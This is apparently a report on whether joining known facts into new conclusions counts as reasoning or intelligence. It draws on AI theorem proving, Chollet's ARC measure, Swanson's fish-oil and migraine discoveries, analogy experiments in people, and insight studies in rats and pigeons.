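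In autumn 2026, an internal OpenAI model proved that Landau–Siegel zeros do not exist, settling a question in number theory that had been open for decades. According to 新智元's *OpenAI破译数论百年悬案，揭开P≠NP重大线索！千禧年神题逼近了* (2026), the proof took eight pages. Bryce Kerr shortened it to six and Ben Green of Oxford to five, which an expert can check in a few hours. Jared Duker Lichtman, a number theorist at Stanford, said that the existence of such proofs strongly suggests P≠NP. That seems too strong, since P versus NP is about how the work grows with problem size across a family of problems, and this is a single theorem. The proof is better evidence that a short chain can be very hard to find, even for people who can follow it easily.

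### Rules of thumb

In 1956, Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon wrote the Logic Theorist, one of the first programs to search for routes selectively. It looked for proofs in symbolic logic. *The Logic Theory Machine* explains that the program relied on heuristics like those that people use to solve problems. A heuristic is a rule of thumb that usually shortens a search but doesn't guarantee success. A systematic program could instead have listed every possible proof in order of length until it reached the right one.

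The program mostly worked backwards. To prove "A implies C", for example, it could look for a theorem it already had of the form "A implies B", and then try to prove "B implies C". In the terms of this report, it was looking for a bridge. It also compared the forms of the formulas to avoid wasting time on theorems that looked nothing like the one required.

Newell, Shaw and Simon tested the Logic Theorist on the second chapter of *Principia Mathematica*, in which Alfred North Whitehead and Bertrand Russell had derived theorems of logic from a few axioms. *The Logic Theorist and its children* reports that the program proved 38 of the first 52 theorems, and that one of its proofs was more elegant than Whitehead and Russell's. The three researchers listed the program as a co-author when they wrote this up, and the *Journal of Symbolic Logic* did not publish the paper. The program failed to prove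 the other 14 theorems, which a systematic search would have reached given enough time and memory.

Whitehead and Russell's own system allowed every step in the elegant proof. They knew these steps better than anyone, yet they had published a clumsier proof. Newell, Shaw and Simon had told the program how to search but not what it would find, so R3 holds for the proof, though not for the heuristics. A deflationist could fairly say that most of the intelligence was in the heuristics, which came from people.

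### Poincaré's sieve

Half a century earlier, the mathematician Henri Poincaré had written that "invention is discernment, choice." Bayesian Spectacles' *Henri Poincaré* reproduces a long passage from his essay "Mathematical Creation", in which he argues that anyone can make new combinations of known mathematical entities, but there is no end to them and most are of no interest. He thought the most fruitful combinations often join elements from distant fields, although most combinations of that kind are useless too.

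Poincaré's main evidence was his own work. He had spent fifteen days trying to prove that a certain class of functions could not exist. Then one evening he drank black coffee, could not sleep, and felt ideas collide until pairs of them locked together. By morning he had shown that the functions did exist. Later, while stepping onto an omnibus and thinking about something else, he suddenly saw that the transformations he had used to define them were the same as those of non-Euclidean geometry. He already knew both subjects, and his discovery was the connection between them.

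Poincaré suspected that the unconscious mind combines ideas blindly, and that a sense of mathematical beauty lets only the promising combinations reach consciousness. He thought conscious work was needed beforehand to activate the relevant ideas, which limits what gets combined, and again afterwards because some of the elegant ideas that reach consciousness are false. He admitted that this was "very hypothetical", and a few memories of successful days are poor evidence about what an unconscious mind does.

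Poincaré was surer that no machine could choose well. The rules for doing so are "felt rather than formulated", and he could not imagine a mechanical sieve that applied them. The Logic Theorist was a crude mechanical sieve, but it used rules its makers could state. Neural networks are a better answer to Poincaré. Nesterov observes that anyone can now train a network to beat a chess grandmaster, but nobody can explain from its numbers what chess insight it uses. A machine can therefore choose well by rules that nobody has formulated. Developers can also train language models to search better, though how much that adds is a separate question.

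### A program that tries everything

Finding a route nobody supplied does not by itself prove intelligence, even if it is reasoning, according to R4. A program could list all 10 trillion ten-step routes, check each one, and print the first that works, without being told which links to use. Its proof might be identical, line for line, to a gifted mathematician's, but hardly anyone would call the program intelligent.

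The blind program does select, but only after making every combination. Poincaré wrote that the inventor's work is to eliminate useless combinations, "or rather to avoid the trouble of making them", and the program never avoids that trouble. Newell and Simon similarly held in their Turing Award lecture, *Computer Science as Empirical Inquiry*, that the amount of search a system does is no measure of its intelligence, which shows in how much search it avoids.

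Someone also has to decide what a blind search should list. One example is the question of how few colours are needed to paint the plane so that no two points exactly one unit apart have the same colour. For nearly seventy years mathematicians knew only that the answer was between four and seven. In 2018 Aubrey de Grey ruled out four with a network of 1,581 points. When an OpenAI model ruled out five in 2026, Gasarch (2026), in *Conjectures that I thought would not be proved in my lifetime....were*, at first assumed that it had cleverly searched for a larger network. The model had instead proved that any five-colouring would yield a "weakly measurable" (roughly, better-behaved) one, and then that no weakly measurable five-colouring exists. Measurable colourings were an old idea, but using them to get a result about all colourings was new.

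A theorem of Nicolaas de Bruijn and Paul Erdős implies that some finite network must need six colours, so a program that listed networks would eventually find one, though it might take longer than the age of the universe. The model needed less work because it took a completely different approach.

### Chollet's measure

If avoiding search is what counts, one would like to measure it. The AI researcher François Chollet offered the most detailed proposal in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019). Chollet defines intelligence as skill-acquisition efficiency, or how well a system turns what it starts with and what it experiences into skill at new tasks. Leaving out the weights for how much each task matters, the formula averages this quantity over tasks:

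(skill × generalisation difficulty) ÷ (priors + experience)

Priors and experience, below the line, and generalisation difficulty, above it, are all measured against the shortest program that solves the task well enough. Priors are the share of that program that the system in effect already has before training. Experience is the relevant new information it receives during training, on the same scale. Generalisation difficulty is the share that someone would still have to write even if they had the untrained system and the shortest program that handles all the training examples perfectly.

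For example, suppose two systems reach the same skill at a task with a generalisation difficulty of 0.8, and both start with priors of 0.1. One needs experience of 0.1 and the other needs 0.7. Dividing the difficulty by the sum of priors and experience gives 0.8/0.2 = 4 for the first system and 0.8/0.8 = 1 for the second. The first system scores higher because it reached the same skill with a quarter of the information. These numbers are illustrative, because no general procedure can calculate the length of the shortest program exactly.

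Chollet divides by priors and experience because developers can otherwise produce skill with unlimited built-in knowledge or training data. The formula therefore deals well with memorisation. A system that already contains the answer has nothing left to generalise, so it gets almost no credit.

Chollet's measure deals less well with blind search. It does exclude one kind of enumerator, which returns the shortest program that fits its examples. Such a system can succeed only on tasks with a generalisation difficulty of zero, which add nothing to its score. But a program could generate candidates blindly and then use some better rule than shortness to choose among those that fit. The formula has no term for how many candidates the program tried. Chollet acknowledges that the measure covers only efficiency with information, and lists efficiency with computation, time and energy as possible additions.

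The omission matters in Chollet's own test, ARC, which its designers tried to make resistant to both memory and brute force. The solver sees a few examples of a coloured grid before and after some transformation, infers the rule, and applies it to a new grid. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) explains that every puzzle follows a different logic, so nobody can prepare for any of them in advance. Even so, in ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024), Chollet reported that basic brute-force enumeration had reached up to 50% on the first version years before OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 5% in 2024.

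The same article reports that o3, an OpenAI model now long out of date, scored 75.7% with six attempts per puzzle and 87.5% with 1,024. The cost per puzzle was about $26 in the first case and about $4,560 in the second. ARC Prize could pay a person roughly $5 to solve one. Chollet denied that o3 was just applying brute force, and guessed that it searched through possible chains of thought with the trained model as a guide. ARC Prize nevertheless required reported scores to include efficiency, such as the cost of computing. *Did OpenAI Just Solve Abstract Reasoning?* also treats the amount of computing used on a new puzzle as important.

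The amount of search alone would not be a good measure either, because producing a memorised route takes no search. To distinguish reasoning from both blind enumeration and memory, an evaluator has to measure the number of attempts and the information supplied beforehand. ARC Prize knew how many attempts o3 had made but much less about the information it had been given. OpenAI said it had trained the model on 75% of ARC's public training puzzles and gave no further details.

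Some also doubt the definition itself. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) warns that it could end up measuring aptitude for one kind of puzzle, and a speaker in the dialogue *On a measure of intelligence* (2024) doubts that acquiring skills efficiently is all we mean by intelligence. Chollet wanted a definition that researchers could use, and never claimed that his was the one true definition.

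Chollet says that to cope with novelty, a system needs a stock of reusable functions and the ability to recombine them into a new program when a new task arrives. He thought earlier language models had plenty of functions but couldn't recombine them, since they could only fetch a stored program and apply it. This is a severe standard, and Chollet was for years a prominent critic of language models. Yet a system can meet it by recombining functions it already has.

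## Has joining published facts ever produced a discovery?

In 1986 Don Swanson, an information scientist at the University of Chicago, published the hypothesis that fish oil might help people with Raynaud's disease, in which cold or emotional stress makes the small blood vessels of the fingers and toes constrict. Swanson was not a physician and had run no experiment. He took every link in his argument from articles other people had published, and doctors later tested his conclusion.

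### Fish oil and Raynaud's disease

Swanson drew on two sets of articles. One described how fish oil affects the blood and blood vessels, and the other described how they are unusual in people with Raynaud's. The two sets overlapped on three points.

- Blood viscosity: fish oil makes blood flow more easily, and some Raynaud's patients have abnormally thick blood.
- Platelet aggregation: fish oil makes platelets, the cell fragments that start a clot, less likely to clump together, and clumping platelets may obstruct the flow in Raynaud's.
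- Vascular reactivity: fish oil makes blood vessels less quick to constrict, and a Raynaud's attack is a constriction.

Each of these links fish oil to Raynaud's disease. Swanson (1987), in *Two medical literatures that are logically but not bibliographically connected*, compared 25 articles on fish oil with 34 on Raynaud's. A chain of reasoning connected the two groups, although no citations linked them.

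Accounts differ on how Swanson found the link. Clarivate's *Linking literatures* (1994), an essay by Eugene Garfield, the founder of the Science Citation Index, describes a deliberate search. According to Garfield, Swanson noticed that "blood" was an important subheading in the Raynaud's literature, looked for things that affect the blood, and came to fish oil. But Aamot (2014), in *Literature-based discovery for Oceanographic climate science*, cites a later explanation by Swanson and his colleague Neil Smalheiser that the discovery was an accident. Swanson was in a better position to know than Garfield, whose version describes how the search might have gone if Swanson had already had a method.

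In April 1988 researchers at Albany Medical College reported a controlled trial of fish oil in 32 Raynaud's patients. Swanson (1989), in *Verification of Results That Logically Related Noninteractive Literatures Are Potential Sources*, quotes their conclusion that the supplements "may improve tolerance to cold exposure and delay the onset of vasospasm", the sudden narrowing of blood vessels. The full paper, published the next year, reported a benefit only in patients with primary Raynaud's, whose attacks are not caused by another illness. The trial was small, and it tested only whether fish oil helps, so it could not show that thinner blood was the reason. Still, the result could have contradicted the hypothesis, but it supported the hypothesis in patients with primary Raynaud's.

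### The A-B-C model

Swanson then deliberately looked for more cases. In 1988 he linked magnesium deficiency to migraine through eleven intermediate topics. One was spreading depression, a wave of suppressed activity that moves across the surface of the brain. Magnesium can inhibit it, and it may be involved in migraine attacks. Another was epilepsy, which some researchers had modelled in magnesium-deficient rats and others had associated with migraine. Swanson and Smalheiser wrote in *Undiscovered Public Knowledge* that by 1996 more than 12 research groups had reported either low magnesium in migraine patients or improvement with supplements.

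The general pattern has three terms. One literature establishes that A influences B, and another establishes that B influences C. Someone who reads both can infer that A might influence C. Swanson required two things of the literatures before he would call the link undiscovered:

- They are complementary, meaning that together they suggest something that neither suggests alone.
- They are noninteractive, meaning that neither cites the other and no third article cites both.

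There is nothing to find unless the first condition holds, and somebody has probably already found the connection if the second doesn't. Swanson and Smalheiser thought that such pairs of literatures arise because scientists divide into specialties small enough to keep up with. The number of possible connections between specialties grows much faster than the number of articles, and nobody has the job of looking for those connections.

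The test for novelty covers only what is in print. Swanson and Smalheiser acknowledge that the A-C link may already have occurred to someone, but say they are concerned only with the published record. In the fish oil case, someone else may well have had the idea. Swanson does not say in his letter about the Albany trial that the doctors had read his article, and if they had not, they must have thought of fish oil themselves.

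Even the printed record is hard to search completely. *The promise of connected science* quotes Michael Nielsen's book *Reinventing Discovery*, which says that a few papers before Swanson's had tentatively suggested a connection between magnesium deficiency and migraine, mostly in passing. Most scientists ignored them. Strictly speaking, then, the magnesium hypothesis was not new in 1988. Swanson added the case for taking it seriously, which he also built from published facts.

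### Why facts about the world do not simply chain

Suppose that 100 birds live on an island. Ten are penguins, and the other 90 can fly. All the penguins are birds, and 90% of the birds can fly, which are stronger links than medical researchers usually have. Joining these two facts suggests that a penguin on the island can probably fly, but none of them can.

In Swanson's notation, all 10 A's are among the 100 B's, and 90 of the B's are C's, but the 10 B's that are not C's are the 10 A's. If every B were a C, every A would be too, which is why the deductions in logic textbooks never fail in this way. A valid deduction also stays valid whatever else one learns, but here one more fact about penguins overturns the conclusion.

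Causal links have the same weakness. Fish oil thins the blood, and some Raynaud's patients have thick blood, but it does not follow that fish oil will help them. The thick blood might be a result of the disease rather than a cause. Fish oil might thin it too little to matter, or might thin blood in healthy volunteers but not in these patients. Aamot says the inference steps are "not logically sound", although they can produce interesting results. Swanson and Smalheiser wrote that the point was to draw attention to an association between A and C that might be worth investigating, not to prove a link.

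Two of their other cases show what can go wrong. One concerns the amino acid arginine and somatomedin C, a hormone with several known benefits. When doctors infuse arginine into the bloodstream, the body releases growth hormone, which raises somatomedin C. Swanson inferred that arginine taken by mouth might raise it too. But the evidence came from infusions, and swallowed arginine may not have the same effect.

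The other case is the anti-inflammatory drug indomethacin. Clinical evidence already suggested that it might protect people against Alzheimer's disease. Swanson and Smalheiser found a different chain connecting the drug to the disease, which implied that indomethacin could make patients' cognitive problems worse. The two chains linked the same drug to the same disease but had opposite implications. Someone who had found only one chain could not have told from it that the other existed.

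Long chains are also more likely to contain a false link. Going from A to Z takes 25 links. If the argument needs all of them, and each independently has a 95% chance of being true, the chance that the whole chain holds is 0.95²⁵, or about 28%.

| Reliability of each link | Chance that 2 links hold | Chance that 25 links hold |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 81% | 7% |
| 95% | 90% | 28% |
| 99% | 98% | 78% |

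These figures are the chance that the whole chain holds, and Z might be true for some unrelated reason even if the chain fails. They also assume that the links are independent. If the links tend to hold or fail together, for instance because they all rely on the same laboratory technique, the chance that all 25 hold is higher than 28%. A scientist can also keep the probability from falling so far by testing a conclusion halfway along, say M, and continuing from there if it passes.

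Each extra link in a chain weakens the hypothesis, but Swanson's chains had only two links each. In the migraine case, he also had eleven chains connecting the same two topics. If, for illustration, each chain had only a 30% chance of holding and they were independent, the chance that at least one held would be about 98%. Extra chains still strengthen a hypothesis in practice, although real ones are unlikely to be independent, and one that holds may have too weak an effect to notice.

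### Five billion pairs

The reader who quoted Nielsen's account of Swanson also asked why, if so much was being missed, other people were not making discoveries by searching the literature. Part of the reason is that there are too many pairs of concepts for one person to check. A list of 100,000 scientific concepts contains about 5 billion pairs, and spending one minute on each, without sleeping, would take about 9,500 years.

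Requiring a bridge does not narrow this down much. If each concept appears in print alongside 1,000 others, two steps from any starting point give a million routes, which is ten times the number of concepts on the list, so most concepts will have some bridge to most others. Longer chains would multiply the possible hypotheses, as Henry Small and Eugene Garfield (1989) noted in a letter printed alongside one of Swanson's. They suggested that the real path from fish oil to Raynaud's might run through two or more intermediate steps. They thought that "such diversity might be a good thing", but somebody would have to sort through the hypotheses.

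Ranking the candidates by computer helps less than one might hope. In *Extending the mutual information measure to rank inferred literature relationships*, Wren (2004) ranked everything indirectly connected with each disease by the number of bridges. Fish oil came 1,025th on the list for Raynaud's, and magnesium 166th for migraine. Ranking by mutual information, a statistical measure of how strongly terms go together, lowered them to 1,512th and 458th. Wren warns against treating Swanson's hypotheses as the correct answers, since some of the thousand candidates above fish oil may be good ideas too, but a doctor who could run only one trial would not have chosen fish oil from this list.

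Swanson's successors built a research field, literature-based discovery, around programs that search for such links. For years, they mostly tested whether the programs could find Swanson's own cases again. In *Using Latent Semantic Indexing for Literature Based Discovery*, Gordon and Dumais describe one of these replications, in which simple word counts led from articles on Raynaud's to the topic "blood" and from there to "blood viscosity". The researchers already knew which link they were looking for, and they intended the method to support a qualified medical researcher who could interpret the lists. Aamot reports that another program rediscovered the magnesium link partly because its language software had read "mg", the abbreviation for milligram, as magnesium.

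A fairer test splits the medical literature at a certain date, has a program propose links from the older part, and checks whether the two linked terms appear together in the newer part. Aamot describes the first systematic comparison of this kind. The most precise method was right about 8.8% of the time and found 54% of the later pairs. The most thorough method found 88% of them, but only 2.3% of its proposals were right. The test is crude because two terms can appear in one article without anybody having discovered anything, and a good hypothesis that nobody has yet pursued counts as a mistake.

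The scores are low partly because so few pairs are worth pursuing. Suppose that 5,000 of the 5 billion pairs are, and that a filter correctly judges 99% of the good pairs and 99% of the bad ones. It keeps 4,950 good pairs, but also about 50 million bad ones, so only about one in every 10,000 pairs it keeps is worth pursuing.

### Gwern's daydreaming loop

Language models make it much easier to consider a pair of concepts, because a program can prompt a model to consider any two. *LLM Daydreaming* (Gwern, 2025), by a pseudonymous essayist, takes up Patel's question about the missing discoveries and suggests that one thing models lack is idle thought. People often have ideas while their minds wander, but a model works only when somebody prompts it. The essay proposes a loop to supply this idle thought.

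1. The program draws two concepts at random from a store of facts.
2. A generator, which is a language model, looks for a connection between them that is not obvious.
3. A critic, also a language model, scores the result from 1 to 10 for novelty, coherence and usefulness.
4. The program adds the best ideas to the store, where later draws can combine them with something else.

Gwern argues that combining concepts in pairs is enough, since a useful pair goes back into the store and can later be combined with a third concept. The loop relies on the idea that judging is easier than inventing, just as laughing at a pun is easier than making one.

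Nearly all the draws would lead nowhere, and Gwern calls their cost a "daydreaming tax". Gwern's rough guess, by analogy with the human brain, is that idle thought might cost up to 20 times as much as the useful work, and that a good solution might be about a hundred times as expensive as an ordinary model's answer. Restricting the draws to concepts that look related would save money, but the remote connections may be the valuable ones.

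The essay's starting point, that no model had produced a genuine breakthrough, is out of date, but the proposal does not depend on it. Money may not be the main obstacle. If considering a pair cost one cent, considering all 5 billion once would cost $50 million, which a large AI company could afford. Building a good critic is harder. A critic that was right 99% of the time would still let through about 50 million bad ideas, and 99% is optimistic for a model that has only the text to go on. An ideal reader could have studied every article Swanson used and still not have known whether fish oil worked. In mathematics a program can check a finished proof, so the loop would have a much better critic there than in medicine.

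### Can a model pick the right papers?

Liu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *ResearchBench*, tested the selection step directly. They treat a scientific hypothesis as a combination of a research question and a few "inspirations", which are pieces of knowledge from elsewhere. For backpropagation, the standard method of training neural networks, the question was how to adjust a network with several layers, and the inspiration was the chain rule from calculus. With a single inspiration, their model of discovery comes down to a product:

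P(h | b) ≈ P(i | b) × P(h | b, i)

Here b is the background, i the inspiration and h the hypothesis. The first factor on the right-hand side is the chance of picking the correct inspiration given the background, and the second is the chance of forming the hypothesis given both. These are close to finding a route and joining the links, respectively.

The researchers collected 1,386 papers published in 2024, across 12 disciplines, and used a language model to extract each paper's question, inspirations and hypothesis. Specialists checked the extractions for 62 papers and found no major errors in 91.9%. For each paper, the researchers then gave a model under test the research question and the titles and abstracts of 75 candidate papers. Two or three of these were the real inspirations, and the rest were decoys drawn in roughly equal numbers from closely related work, the same discipline and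 other disciplines. The model had to narrow the 75 down to 15 and then to 3.

OpenAI's GPT-4o, the best of the models tested, kept a real inspiration 45.65% of the time, compared with 4% for picking at random. Larger models did better, but the gains shrank with size. Among Meta's Llama models, the score rose from 12% with 1 billion parameters to 38% with 8 billion, but only to 45% with 70 billion. Results also varied widely by subject, with GPT-4o scoring 75% in energy science and 35% in physics.

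Liu and colleagues suggest that models may have picked up associations during training that scientists have not yet recognised. But at least part of the result may be due to GPT-4o favouring papers that resembled the question, which often works because most research builds on closely related work. When it made a wrong choice in the final three, it chose a closely related decoy about a hundred times as often as one from another discipline. Favouring similar papers would have been little use to Swanson, because the two literatures he joined had no links to each other.

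The test also includes the answer among the options, and choosing from 75 candidates is far easier than choosing from everything ever published. But all the models tested are several generations old by late 2026, so the level at which they stalled doesn't show what current models can do.

Even when Liu and colleagues gave models the research question and the real inspirations, the best model's hypotheses covered only about 57% of the key points. In a separate task, Claude 3.5 Sonnet picked the real hypothesis over a decoy 82% of the time, but several models scored near or below the 50% expected from guessing. Llama with 8 billion parameters changed its choice on 92% of the pairs when the researchers swapped the order of the options.

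### Where the judgement comes in

Fish oil thins the blood and some Raynaud's patients have thick blood, so fish oil might help them. Anyone who saw the two findings side by side could have drawn that conclusion.

Swanson saw the two literatures side by side partly by luck, if his own account is right, and a deflationist can fairly give him less credit for that. But he still had to recognise that this pair deserved months of reading when thousands of others did not. He had to decide whether the two literatures described the same changes in the blood, whether those changes were large enough to matter, and whether anything else about fish oil counted against the connection. In the magnesium case he did this for eleven bridges, after reading hundreds of papers. Swanson and Smalheiser wrote that recognising meaningful associations takes "a high level of subject expertise", and they designed their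 software to prompt a human reader, not to replace one. Swanson managed all this as a mathematician and information scientist, which Bekhuis (2006) calls striking in *Conceptual biology, hypothesis discovery, and text mining*, and he seems to have acquired the expertise he needed by reading.

Swanson had a good reason to try fish oil, but nobody had evidence that it worked until the Albany doctors ran the trial, which was a separate step from both chaining and judgement.

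These cases also weaken D2, the premise that joining links is routine, which was granted in the counter-argument. Joining links is routine in a deduction, because two true links of the right form always make a true conclusion. When the links are findings about blood or migraine, both can be true and the conclusion false, so somebody has to judge whether the join is sound. A deflationist who wants to keep D2 for empirical science has to call that judgement routine too, but the programs that tried to automate it were wrong more than nine times out of ten.

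## Does it matter whether the reasoner was told what to combine?

If Swanson had handed a colleague the right two piles of articles, the colleague would have had a much easier task than Swanson did. In the counter-argument, this difference counts in the reasoner's favor, since under R3 nobody told the reasoner which links to use or in what order. Psychologists have measured how much such help matters by giving it to some people and withholding it from others. Patent examiners similarly ask whether anything already published suggested the combination used in an invention.

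### The doctor and the general

In a problem made famous by the psychologist Karl Duncker, a doctor must destroy a stomach tumour that surgeons cannot remove, while sparing the healthy tissue around it. Strong rays would destroy both the tumour and the healthy tissue in their path, and weak rays would harm neither. One good answer is to aim several weak rays from different directions so that they meet at the tumour. Few people think of this unaided. Duncker found that only 2 of 42 people gave this answer, and he had prompted both of them.

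Gick and Holyoak (1980), in *Analogical Problem Solving*, gave students a story about a general who wants to capture a fortress. Many roads lead to it, but each has mines that will explode under a large force. The general therefore splits the army into small groups, which take different roads and arrive together. The doctor needs the same idea, with rays in place of soldiers.

In one experiment, students worked through a booklet containing the story and then the tumour problem, with a note that the story might give them hints. Of these students, 76% proposed rays from several directions, compared with 8% of those without the story.

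In another experiment, students memorised three stories for what they thought was a recall test. They then tried the tumour problem, to which only the general's story was relevant. Twelve were told that one of the stories might give them a hint, and 11 of them found the solution. Of the 15 who were not told this, only three found it, and two of those gave a partial version and said they had not thought of using the stories. The two groups had remembered the general's story about equally well, recalling on average 32 and 34 of its 43 statements.

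| What the students had | Did they get a hint to use a story? | Share who found the solution |
|---|---|---|
| No story | No | 8% of 50 |
| The general's story in front of them | Yes | 76% of 47 |
| Three memorised stories | Yes | 92% of 12 |
| Three memorised stories | No | 20% of 15 |
| The general's story alone, memorised | Only after a first attempt | 43% of 37 before the hint, 76% by the end |

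The students who got no hint had the story in memory, so they met D1. The other group's success suggests that these students could also have applied the story, an ability that counts as routine under D2. Yet most of them did not solve the problem, because it did not occur to them that a story about a fortress was relevant to a tumour. The hint did not explain the connection, or even identify which story to use.

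Catrambone and Holyoak (1989) describe success before a hint as a measure of both noticing and applying an analogy, and success after it as a measure of applying the analogy only. Dividing the first rate by the second therefore estimates the share of people who notice the analogy. This gives about 22% for the three memorised stories (20% divided by 92%) and about 57% for the single story (43% divided by 76%). Both figures are probably too high, since a few students would have solved the problem without any story, and two of the 37 solved it before seeing the story. Bauernschmidt repeated the experiment in the thesis *Analogical problem solving and prospective memory* and also found a clear benefit from the hint.

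A deflationist can say that the students who missed the connection failed to remember something at the right moment, and that this is a failure of memory, not reasoning. The experiment cannot rule this out, because it does not show what goes on in a person who notices the connection. But a deflationist who says this can no longer claim that knowing the links and being able to join them is enough. They must also accept that remembering the right thing at the right moment accounts for most of the difference between success and failure, whether it is called memory or reasoning.

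A better objection is that the experiment made noticing unusually hard. The students thought they were taking a memory test and then doing something else. Outside a laboratory, people often meet a useful idea while they are still stuck on the problem. Christensen and Schunn (2005) tested that situation with insight problems and found that people sometimes used a relevant cue that nobody had pointed out. Gick and Holyoak had earlier given 20 students the story after a first attempt at the tumour problem, but found no benefit from that order. The 20% figure therefore applies to one arrangement and is not a general rate for noticing useful connections.

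Hints can also do harm. In another version of the story, the general digs a tunnel under the mines. Eight of the ten students who read this version suggested operating on the patient or pushing a tube through to the tumour, even though the problem says that an operation is impossible. Only five of ten students without a story did so. Even the useful story led students to offer fewer other ideas, an average of 1.17 compared with 2.12 for those who had no story. Considering fewer ideas saves effort if the hint is right, but a person with a misleading hint may never reach the good idea.

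### Reasoning in rats

In 1929 the psychologist Norman Maier proposed that reasoning differs from learning in that it combines separate experiences. According to Maier and Schneirla's textbook *Principles of Animal Psychology* (1964, first published in 1935), an animal learns by connecting experiences that occur together, and it reasons when it spontaneously combines parts of experiences it had on separate occasions. Such reasoning is very close to what this report calls composition.

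Maier's main experiment used a table with one corner fenced off.

1. Rats explored the room and the table for several days, and learned to climb between the table and the floor.
2. Maier put food in the fenced corner and added a raised walkway that led to it from elsewhere in the room. Three ladders led up to the walkway. He guided each rat up one of the ladders to the food, and then let it make the trip twice more.
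3. He put the rat on the table, in front of the fence, with the food on the other side.

The rats struggled at the fence and ran back and forth. Then they went down to the floor, crossed to the ladder they knew, and climbed it to the food. They had never made this whole journey before. Rats that had learned different ladders took different routes, and rats failed if they had missed either the exploration or the trips up the ladder.

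Maier also tried to show that reasoning and learning are separate abilities. In a simpler test with three tables, a rat ate at one table, and Maier then carried it to another and let it find its way back. He scored the results so that guessing gave 0% and perfect choices gave 100%. On some days, the habit from the day before led to the same table as the rat's latest meal, and on other days it led to the wrong one. If the two abilities simply add up, then:

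- reasoning + habit = 89.1
- reasoning − habit = 70.1

Adding the equations and halving the result gives 79.6 for reasoning, and subtracting them and halving gives 9.5 for habit. Maier also measured reasoning directly, on days when habit could neither help nor hinder, and got 80.7, close to the calculated value. In rats that had lost between a quarter and two-fifths of the cortex, the outer layer of the brain, the direct measurement fell to 1.1, while the figure for habit, 15.1, did not fall. But for these rats the equations gave 19 for reasoning, a mismatch that Maier and Schneirla attribute to chance. The injuries clearly damaged something that the three-table test needed and habit did not. It is less clear whether this was a general ability to reason, since the task also required the rats to remember where they had just eaten.

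That memory mattered, because a reasoner that has all the links can still join the wrong ones if it cannot keep them apart. In Maier and Curtis, *A Further Analysis of Reasoning in Rats*, 46 rats took five of these tests a day for 20 days. They chose correctly about 18 times out of 20 on the first test of the day, but only about 16 times out of 20 from the third test on, because by then they usually had to choose between two tables that had both held food that day. When the order of the tables delayed this choice until the fourth test, the drop also came at the fourth test.

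### Hull's loaded dice

Clark Hull, a leading behaviourist, accepted that simple association could not explain Maier's results. But he thought Maier had only named them. Saying that the rats formed a new pattern out of old experiences does not explain how they found the right pattern. *A Gestalt Versus a Stimulus Response Analysis of Reasoning in the Rat* (Graziano, 1956) quotes Hull's 1935 remark that chance must play some part in solving problems, but "the dice of chance must be loaded in some way". Hull wanted to show how habits could make the right solution more likely. In a 1936 lecture, he asked whether adaptive behaviour follows the principles of the ordinary physical world or requires "spiritual essences".

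Hull's explanation is easiest to follow in a maze with a starting box and three other boxes, called U, X and H.

1. A hungry rat learns to run from the start to X for food, and from U to X for food. The sight of U begins to make the rat prepare to eat.
2. The same rat, now thirsty but not hungry, learns to run from the start to U and from the start to H, with water at both. U still makes it prepare to eat, and through repetition this response becomes attached to the beginning of the path to U.
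3. The experimenter puts the rat at the start, hungry, and blocks the direct path to X. Both other paths have led to water, but only the path to U is also connected with eating. The rat therefore takes it, and once in U it runs to X out of habit.

The rat has joined start→U to U→X, with U as the bridge, although nobody taught it the combination. According to Hull, it did this without thinking about the maze. His account gives the deflationary argument a mechanism. In D2, joining is routine, and Hull describes a routine that would also choose what to join.

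Hull's account, unlike Maier's, predicts that the order of training matters, because U cannot make a rat prepare to eat until the rat has learned that U leads to food. If the water runs come first, the rat's choice is not biased. On Maier's account, a rat that has had all the experiences should be able to combine them whatever order they came in.

Graziano tested this with 37 rats, and the result supported neither side. On their first test, seven of the 12 rats that had the food runs first chose correctly, as did eight of the 15 that had the water runs first. Both results are about what guessing would give. In another group of ten, nine chose correctly, but those rats had been hungry during their water training and had come to avoid H, which alone may explain why they took the other path. Both main groups improved on later tests, but by then they had eaten at the end of the correct route,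 which could have taught it to them. The groups were small, and Graziano used closed alleys where Maier had used open walkways, so the experiment is weak evidence against either theory.

### Pigeons with a box and a banana

In 1917 Wolfgang Köhler reported that a chimpanzee, after failing several times to reach a hanging banana by jumping, suddenly moved a box towards it, climbed up and took the fruit. Köhler called this insight, but nobody knew exactly what his chimpanzees had learned before the experiment. Epstein, Kirshnit and colleagues repeated the test with 11 pigeons whose relevant training they controlled (*'Insight' in the pigeon*, 1984).

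They taught some of the birds to push a small box towards a green spot on the chamber wall, and they kept changing the spot's position. Separately, they taught the birds to climb onto a fixed box and peck a toy banana overhead. The birds also learned that jumping and flying at the banana brought no reward. In the test, the banana hung out of reach, the box stood away from it, and there was no green spot.

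The first three birds behaved in much the same way. Each bird stretched towards the banana and looked back and forth between it and the box. Then the bird suddenly began to push the box towards the banana, correcting the direction as it went. It stopped the box in the right place, climbed onto it and pecked the banana. This took a minute or two. A fourth bird needed 24 minutes, mostly under bright film lights that seemed to disturb it.

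Other birds had missed part of the training.

- Two had learned to peck but not to climb, and never reached the banana.
- Two had learned to climb and peck but not to push, and never pushed the box.
- Two had learned to push, but not towards anything. They pushed the box around aimlessly, and one of them reached the banana after 14 minutes.

Epstein and colleagues called the successful performances "genuinely novel" because no bird had ever been rewarded for pushing the box towards the banana. They also explained most of the steps without appealing to insight. They attributed the looking back and forth to two competing habits. Pushing then brought the box under the banana, the sight that had always led the bird to climb. They admitted that they did not know why the birds pushed towards the banana at all. Learning to peck the banana helped, since birds that had never learned to do so pushed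 towards it only after they had learned. Epstein (1987), in *The Spontaneous Interconnection of Four Repertoires of Behavior in a Pigeon*, later reported that a pigeon with four separate skills opened a door, pushed out the box behind it, climbed up and pecked the banana in just under four minutes.

Cook and Fowler (2013), in *"Insight" in pigeons*, tested whether the birds understood what the box was for. They first got two pigeons to solve the original problem, one in 128 seconds and the other in 166. They then offered a choice between two boxes, both of which the pigeons had learned to push. One was flat on top, and the other had a funnel sticking up, so that a bird could not comfortably stand on it. A bird that knew why it needed a box should have picked the flat one. Instead, one bird pushed both around the chamber and never reached the banana. Another reached it in all three of its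 tests, but in one of them it spent most of its effort on the useless box. With only the flat box present, this bird reached the banana in 24 seconds. It also quickly learned to tell the boxes apart when food depended on it, so it could see the difference.

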